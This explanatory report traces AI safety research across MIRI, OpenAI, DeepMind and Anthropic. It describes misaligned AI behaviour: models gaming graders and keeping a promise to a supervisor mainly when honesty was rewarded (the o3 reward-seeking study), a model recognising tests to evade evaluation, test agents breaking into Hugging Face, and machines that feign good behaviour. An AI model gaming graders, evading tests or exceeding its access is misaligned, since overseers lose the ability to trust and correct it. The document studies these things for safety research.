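Giving the program more time to think doesn't help, because finding the bad proof takes time. It won't learn from experience either, because it never takes the $10. Using probabilities also fails when an agent is certain it will not do A. To work out what would follow if it did A, it has to calculate P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0.

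Demski and Garrabrant argue that the standard ideas about agents break down once the agent is part of the world, and that developers who build powerful systems on confused ideas will be in a bad position. They don't imagine future systems written in formal logic, and they mostly don't try to match each puzzle to a particular AI failure. Nobody at MIRI expected a real AI to lose five dollars on the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant compare the work to science, and most other alignment research to engineering. They may be right, but a funder has very little to check, because someone could spend years on the five-and-ten problem without anyone being able to say how much safer AI had become.

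### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues looked for problems that were ready for experiments. Four of the six researchers worked at Google Brain or OpenAI. The group thought that arguing about superintelligence led to needless speculation, so they wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system does something harmful instead. They noted that MIRI had studied a few of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess.

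Each of the five problems kept part of an older, broader worry and left part of it out.

| Problem | What it kept | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A goal can omit most of what people care about | What people do care about |
| Reward hacking | An agent can tamper with its own reward, which sits in the same world as the agent | How such an agent should reason about itself |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check everything a machine does | Work that nobody could judge, however long they looked |
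| Safe exploration | Some mistakes are irreversible | Very little, since engineers already faced this with helicopters and Mars rovers |
| Distributional shift | Good behaviour in training may not last | Systems that behave well in training on purpose |

The first of the "concrete" problems, avoiding side effects, was still partly philosophical. A robot penalised for any change to its surroundings will also try to stop everyone else from changing them, so Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. That comparison fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. Whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing also depends on how the programmer describes the room. The experiment they propose is much simpler than these questions. A robot moves a block through a room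 full of vases, in a new layout each time, and the researcher sees whether it learns to avoid breaking things that nobody mentioned.

Scalable oversight lost the most in the turn to experiments. Amodei and colleagues define it as a problem of limited time. A person who spent a few hours inspecting the office would know whether the robot had done well, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. MIRI's version concerned a creator far less intelligent than its creation, who might not reach the right verdict however long they inspected its work.

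Researchers came to treat distributional shift as a statistical question. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes confident mistakes on noisy ones, and researchers can test whether a better system detects when its predictions are unreliable. In 2014 Nick Bostrom had described a worse problem, a machine that behaves well only until it no longer needs to. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a machine can make its one error where it does the most damage, so good average performance doesn't show that it is safe. Amodei and colleagues raise a similar concern about trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a cheating system. They write that a capable enough agent might spot the trap and do subtler harm elsewhere.

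*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into simple test environments. Two learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward did not capture what the designer wanted. This was expected, since neither had a mechanism for handling such cases. But anyone could now try to do better and compare scores, which was never possible with the five-and-ten problem.

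### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI has changed direction several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build AI smarter than people as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and dropped that idea around 2003. In 2017 it moved its main effort from agent foundations to a new set of "engineering-heavy" projects. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's research push had "largely failed", referring to these projects and not to the earlier work on agent foundations. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It would try to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

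The theorists stayed on until mid-2024. MIRI said that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, before deciding to part ways.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for MIRI's decision. In 2016, when agent foundations was still its main programme, MIRI asked donors for $750,000. The drive raised about $590,000 from 251 of them, and MIRI described itself as fairly short of funds. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for about two years, and had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019. It was also unsure whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for its new work, so it probably did not change direction to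 attract funding.

MIRI's own explanation is that alignment research, there and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". That judgement depends on the deadline as much as on the theory. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 its researchers' median estimate was nine years until AI reached roughly human-level generality. A theory that needs thirty years could be progressing well and still be useless to someone who expects to have nine. The two explanations therefore partly overlap. Companies could hurt theory without cutting its funding, because their success at building AI by trial and error reduced the time theorists thought they had.

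Politicians also listened to MIRI. In 2023 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI had not expected anything like that at the start of the year. One colleague disagreed with the new strategy in a note published with the announcement, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and should aim its technical work at safety standards and regulators.

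Funders' preferences may have mattered more outside MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, published in August 2024, Abram Demski wrote that the job had ended a little over a month earlier and that grant applications had produced nothing yet. That is too short a time to prove much, and governments have since put some money into alignment theory. Besides, funders may have been following MIRI's lead. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay about why the field avoids hard problems, argued that when MIRI declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed.

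Companies also had less and less room for such work. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had been space for research with no obvious commercial use, but that staying insulated from the business was probably harder now. This might explain why companies didn't take up agent foundations later, but it doesn't explain why MIRI stopped. The available evidence suggests that MIRI's leaders stopped because they had lost hope in the work.

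Some of the theory remained in use after the team ended. One MIRI employee, speaking personally, called agent foundations a clear success for its time and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. An employee is not a neutral judge, but this is what Carol Weiss called conceptual influence, and a count of papers wouldn't capture it.

### Looking where the light is

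Those commenters were discussing John Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The argument relies on two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its overseers can't check. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and switches to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He produces something small but tangible, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens with enough newcomers, the field fills up with people like Bob. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because progress is easier to see than importance.

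MIRI did much the same as Alice. It decided that its theoretical work was making no progress, stopped it, and set up a technical governance team. Wentworth would accept that theory was moving too slowly, but his complaint is that researchers in a field that rewards visible progress will treat slowness as a reason to forget the question.

Wentworth tells a separate story about companies. "Sam", the head of an AI company, hears from two safety thinkers, "Eliezer" and "Paul". Eliezer's view implies that the company should stop racing to build powerful AI, while Paul's can be distorted to allow the race, so the company adopts the distorted version as official policy. This is the part of the argument that concerns adoption, and it is only a parable. Any funder who likes results, including a charity with no product to sell, would select Bobs over Alices.

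Wentworth also makes a psychological claim. Carol, a third newcomer, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, making some failures undetectable. She can't think of anywhere to start, so she flinches and finds a reason to work on something easier. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc flinch less, and he would recruit them into a community mostly separate from the existing one.

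Wentworth takes it as given that most researchers are looking in the wrong place, and links to arguments for this elsewhere. The flinching story is also nearly impossible to test, since any reason Carol gives for her choice counts as a rationalisation. Wentworth concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on, so the drift alone can't show that anything has gone wrong.

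One later reviewer of the essay said much of this supposed streetlighting was just a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. The same reviewer thought Wentworth had misdescribed the technical background of people in the MATS training programme, and said the field, including agent foundations, was growing every year. Another reviewer liked the essay but doubted that researchers should always work directly on the big problem, because following curiosity can also produce good work. Demski and Garrabrant had made almost the same argument in defence of agent foundations.

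Experiments can reveal failures nobody had thought to specify. This may be the best argument for them, though neither reviewer makes it. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to turn a circuit into a clock but instead made a radio, which kept time by picking up signals from a nearby computer. A theorist could have predicted that the algorithm would exploit some loophole, but was unlikely to predict that one. On the other hand, Bostrom described machines that feign good behaviour years before any system could do so, and an experimenter working with the systems of 2014 could not have observed it.

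The forum essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trying things, often crude ones, and very little from sophisticated theory, so alignment will probably go the same way. This is a reasonable bet as long as people can see when a system has failed and try again. Carol's worry about sensors is that at some point people won't be able to, and this is the main disagreement between the two camps.

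### Research at four dollars an hour

Work on measurable problems now takes very few resources. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

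The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt with no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

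An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, plus the computing needed for training, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge (Alice's problem), which have no agreed measure of progress. One danger they list in automating this work is that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. They also expect progress to slow on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each test would take so long.

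The agents mostly tried the same things. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of ideas with Shannon entropy, the quantity behind the effective number of topics. Variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly during a run while scores kept rising. The researchers could push the agents towards more novel methods by rejecting familiar ones. In independent audits, the resulting method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

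AI models seem less able to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

With so few pairs, 60% is about 55 right answers, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25. The test may also understate the models' ability. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the human judges spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the best model did little reasoning and could not search the web. Every proposal was for empirical work, so the test did not measure how models rate proposals in agent foundations.

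Other tests also find a gap between models' ability to do research and their ability to choose it. In *rTaste* (2026), the larger models proposed useful small experiments about three times in five, but were worse at judging their own proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers people later published. The models identified the topics a field was working on but rarely its concrete approaches, and experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) found that when models departed from the directions human authors had chosen, they often moved towards scaling up or generalising a result.

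This will probably shift AI safety research further towards questions whose answers can be scored. If a funder can buy 150 tested methods for the price of a day of a researcher's thinking, Bob's advantage over Alice becomes enormous. Theory's share of the field would then fall even if no theorist lost a job. The field's range would shrink only if funders moved money away from theory, or if people came to treat the failures that have benchmarks as the whole problem.

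Easier testing could also have the opposite effect on people. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what they find. Deciding what to measure is conceptual work, and it becomes more valuable as the later steps get easier. Theorists might benefit more directly too. A commenter on MIRI's announcement wanted work on agent foundations to continue so that the field would be ready if AI could speed up the research. A computer can check a proof as mechanically as it scores a benchmark, and it could confirm every step of the five-and-ten argument. People would still have to decide whether the program in that argument is a fair model of an AI, and what "if I took the $10" ought to mean for it.

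## Learning from human feedback at OpenAI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Researchers worried about safety developed the modern version in 2017, and within five years OpenAI was using it to make language models follow customers' instructions. Companies could ignore agent foundations because it had no commercial use. RLHF is a better test of what a company does with a safety idea, because only part of the idea was worth a lot of money.

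### From backflips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward for doing well. Somebody has to write the reward formula, which is easy for a video game with a score and very hard for scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks whose goals nobody could write down. They saw this partly as a safety problem, since a system can earn a badly written reward without doing what its designers intended. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before.

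Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices, using three processes that run at the same time.

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, now usually called a reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the choices people have made so far.

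The reward model gives each clip a score, r, and the two scores imply a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. If they keep picking B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

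Nobody knew how to write a reward for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $36 in labour and $25 in computing.

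When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent became very good at that part. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped, but this depends on people being able to see that something is wrong.

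In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages and often failed to do what users asked. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers for it to imitate, then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

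OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, though it did no better on tests of social bias.

### The question that companies took up

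The two papers use the idea of misalignment for rather different problems. Christiano and colleagues were concerned about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values. Ouyang and colleagues called GPT-3's objective misaligned because predicting web text is not the same as following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A customer would quickly notice the second problem. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

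RLHF then became an ordinary part of machine learning. By one count, preprints on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Yet the hand-compiled table of events in AI safety has no entry for reward modelling after 2017. Apparently, a safety topic can drop out of a history of the field because it has become widely used.

These papers probably didn't displace much safety research. Most machine-learning researchers who work on RLHF would otherwise have worked on something else in machine learning. Companies wanted chatbots that follow instructions, and would have found some way to make them without safety researchers. Other groups were already training models on large collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions, though the safety researchers' method worked better. Raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on two of these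 collections.

But RLHF works only if somebody can tell which output is better. A contractor can choose the clearer of two recipes, but if one of two long computer programs has a hidden flaw, the same contractor may choose the flawed one because it looks right. Training will then reward programs for looking right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had left out this harder form of scalable oversight.

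Delaney and colleagues describe several attempts to solve it, including debate between AI systems and using one AI to judge another's outputs against written principles. In a third approach, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI. Researchers train a stronger AI to imitate the whole team, give the person copies of the stronger AI, and repeat the process. Delaney and colleagues counted such work under human feedback, so the largest category in their survey of company papers combines work on the question companies had adopted with work on the one still open. They thought that debate and the repeated-team method were too undeveloped to help with products already on sale, which gave companies less reason to pursue them.

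### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI publicly pursued the open question for a while. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) acknowledged that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. The company set up a team to solve the problem within four years, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had worked on both the 2017 and the 2022 papers. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over the four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining work.

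According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), OpenAI's existing alignment team was already training AI systems to help people evaluate outputs and to do alignment research, as well as working on human feedback. Most of its members joined Superalignment when it was launched. So the commercial success of RLHF had not stopped OpenAI from working on the harder problem of aligning superintelligent AI by mid-2023, when the company announced that RLHF wouldn't be enough.

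Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had specified how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

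When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked him and set out a different approach, with "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean testing the models then in development and doing much less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe.

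MIRI's leaders had stopped funding theory because they lost faith in it, but there is little sign that the same happened to Superalignment. The team had existed for less than a year and had published experiments in which a weaker AI supervised a stronger one. Kahn's sources describe a group with ambitious ideas and too few chips to try them.

Office politics is a more serious alternative to commercial pressure as an explanation for the team's shortage of computing power. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and after Altman returned, the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its share. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, while another said it had been there from the start. A leadership dispute like this could also happen at a charity. Still, a company that sells access to its models can profitably use any chip it doesn't give a safety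 team, and Leike himself blamed the company's focus on products.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has kept reorganising its safety work. In September 2024 it created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader "chief futurist". In July head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke told staff he was leaving, and OpenAI put the safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. In Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, chief research officer Mark Chen said the change was meant to give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

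The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that separate senior researchers handle biological risk, cybersecurity and other subjects. OpenAI says these researchers all report to the head of safety, while Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

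These changes fit Altman and Brockman's 2024 statement fairly well, since most of them brought safety staff closer to the people building the models. That could give safety researchers more influence over a launch, but it could also leave fewer people whose job is to think about systems that don't exist yet. The organisation chart doesn't show which of these happened.

OpenAI's spending on safety rose sharply in August 2026, after agents it was testing broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new monitoring system increased the computing power needed for the work it covered by about a fifth. The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 was a separate commitment of the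 whole company's computing power to research. The new spending is for monitoring existing models, which this report classes as operational work, and OpenAI found the computing power for it within weeks of the break-in.

OpenAI still treats the older problem as unsolved. In September 2026 it began publishing regular reports on misbehaviour by its models and, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, warned that the industry had yet to solve key alignment problems. In November it gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of the four, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The arrangement helps OpenAI meet a commitment it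 made to the White House, and California was suing the company over its safety record that same week, so outside pressure was probably a major reason for it.

### Pleasing the grader

Apollo and OpenAI researchers had already returned to a problem that RLHF left unsolved. A model trained to satisfy a judge may learn to do that instead of what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave identically whenever the judge rewards honesty.

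To test whether a model puts its grader's preferences ahead of its users', researchers trained two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the automated grader used in training favors one style of code while users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly favors, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

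Højmark and colleagues first tried this method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in most cases. They then applied it to four stages of a single training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favored the grader more at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less between stages.

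Another test measured honesty by how often the model broke a promise to a supervisor. The model had to promise not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any invented documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The 9% figure suggests that the model kept its word mainly when it thought the grader wanted it to. It would have appeared honest to a developer who tested it with a grader known to reward honesty.

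The study covers only one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so it doesn't describe the product that OpenAI sold. The grader in the documents was an automated code scorer, not a model of human preferences, so this was not RLHF in the strict sense. But both methods train a model against a stand-in for what people want. The Pong agent of 2017 exploited a gap in its stand-in but had no concept of a judge, whereas the reasoning of some o3 versions discussed what the grader would accept. Højmark and colleagues suspect that further alignment training may only teach such a model what graders check for.

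### Would the research have happened anyway?

Commercial usefulness clearly shifted the balance of OpenAI's safety research toward making models follow preferences. That work grew enormously, while the Superalignment team, which was assigned to the harder question, couldn't get the chips it had been promised. The evidence that the range of questions also narrowed is much weaker, because OpenAI's researchers were still working on the harder question two years after Superalignment ended, and had published on it with Apollo.

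OpenAI also funded research that few others could have done. The 2017 experiments were cheap enough for almost any university, but InstructGPT needed a 175-billion-parameter model and requests from real customers. The o3 study needed unreleased versions of a commercial model from several points in its training, and its main experiment used 36 retrained copies of each of four versions. Theorists had worried for years about machines that behave well only while it benefits them, but they had none to study until companies built one.

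The usefulness of safety research to companies can also change. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues had reason to think that research on supervising work people can't judge offered companies little immediate benefit. OpenAI had a strong reason to care about this research once agents that cheat or break into other companies' systems had become a legal and commercial problem. Its executives still decide how many chips the research gets, as they did when they turned down the Superalignment team's requests.

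Outsiders can do some of this research without asking OpenAI. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained two openly available models to cheat on programming tests, and Højmark and colleagues used them to check their method. In one of the models, the average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But testing whether the same thing happens during a company's own training requires copies of the model saved during that training, and OpenAI decides who gets its copies.

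## Interpretability at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both built teams to study how language models work internally. Both teams have since stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal, DeepMind's during 2025 and Anthropic's during 2026. Neither company closed its team, and there is no sign that either team ran short of chips as Superalignment did. Both published their reasons, some of which outsiders can check. This makes interpretability a better case than agent foundations or RLHF for distinguishing the effects of scientific evidence from those of institutional pressure.

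### Turning a model back into a program

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides what each neuron is for. Researchers at Anthropic asked whether they could nevertheless reverse engineer a language model into a computer program that people can understand.

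Behavioural tests show only what a model does during the test, but someone who could read the model's algorithms could look for deception directly. Chris Olah, an Anthropic cofounder, still hoped for this in March 2025, when he suggested in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* that knowing a model's algorithms might let companies ensure that AI always follows human rules.

Researchers first tried to understand networks one neuron at a time, but this approach failed on language models. Even in InceptionV1, an early image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, started a project to explain a language model's neurons automatically. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, that the project explained about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure.

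The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With one neuron per concept, 512 neurons can represent only 512 concepts, but they form 512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 pairs. However, a cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, and so does a cat next to some bread. The code therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which seemed a fair assumption, since most sentences involve very few of the concepts a model represents.

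Sparse autoencoders were meant to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first.

1. It takes a list of activations, x.
2. It converts x into a much longer list of features, f, most of which are zero.
3. It uses those features to rebuild the original activations. The copy is x̂.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

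The first term is the error in the copy, and the second grows as more features become active. A larger λ therefore gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, which a person can identify from the text that activates it.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The features were so much easier to interpret that Anthropic thought the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

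Anthropic found a feature in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers boosted it, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers. By March 2025 the company was linking features into circuits. According to TIME, one circuit showed that Claude had selected the word "rabbit" before it began writing the line of verse that would end with it.

### Losing to a simpler tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its leader, Nanda (2025), says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of the year trying to improve its scores for how well the autoencoders copied a model's activations in an interpretable way, and that he didn't learn much from this. Such scores can mislead, because an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can score about as well on common measures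 as one trained on a real model.

Astral Codex Ten describes other disappointments from 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to fire on all sorts of awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on unrelated text.

The DeepMind team started asking what the technique could be used for, and compared it with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. To build a probe for cats, a researcher records a model's activations on text about cats and on other text, then finds the direction that best separates the two sets. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, and classifies text as being about cats if the total is high. It needs labelled examples and doesn't explain how the model works.

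The team published its main comparison in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The hardest prompts were unlike those in the training data and included jailbreaks, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples, and a probe that combined about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar prompts. New autoencoders trained on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

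The comparison wasn't quite fair, because a probe is given examples of the one thing it has to find, while an autoencoder has to divide up everything a model represents before anyone knows what they will look for. An autoencoder could describe a network accurately and still lose to a probe on any single task. But the result also counts against autoencoders as descriptions of a whole network, since a complete list of a model's concepts ought to include harmful intent in a form that still works on new prompts.

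Nanda says that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, but worked less well than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

A case from Anthropic also impressed Nanda. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests because it had become very good at recognising them. Researchers took the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test, subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, and used the difference to steer the model away from thinking it was in a test. They could then measure its behaviour again. Nanda's point is that this subtraction worked without any contribution from years of ambitious reverse engineering. It remains unclear whether the steering removed the model's awareness of tests or only a signal that usually accompanies it, which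 is a question about mechanisms.

### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, both its own and other people's. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as large models working as agents and reasoning at length. More capable models also made new questions testable.

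The Google DeepMind team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that, if reached, would be a real step towards making very capable AI go well. One such goal is stopping future models from thinking that they are being tested. The team then picks a proxy task, which researchers can try on today's models to measure their progress. The team's examples are fairly demanding and include working out a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately given a model, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

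Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and design new ones only after those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity. For example, Nanda says the team had been reading records of Gemini 3's training, which contained a lot of strange behaviour, to see what turned up. But after a set period, ideally two weeks, researchers look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or project.

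This would suit some discoveries better than others. A programme that takes five years to produce anything useful will fail every check before then, and reverse engineering a whole network may be such a programme. Wentworth, who compared safety researchers to a drunk searching under a streetlight, would presumably see this approach as another example. Nanda, by contrast, says that because models have improved, researchers can get evidence about questions that used to leave them fumbling in the dark.

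The DeepMind team also called on researchers in companies and universities who shared its goals to take the same approach, so if the field's priorities changed afterwards, DeepMind's influence would be one reason among several. Still, the team tried to persuade people with results they could check. An employer that only wanted useful products would not have needed to publish the failure of its own team's favourite technique.

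### Eighteen months at Anthropic

Anthropic's team kept the ambitious aim for longer. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had historically focused on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also kept some basic science on how models think and how training generalises.

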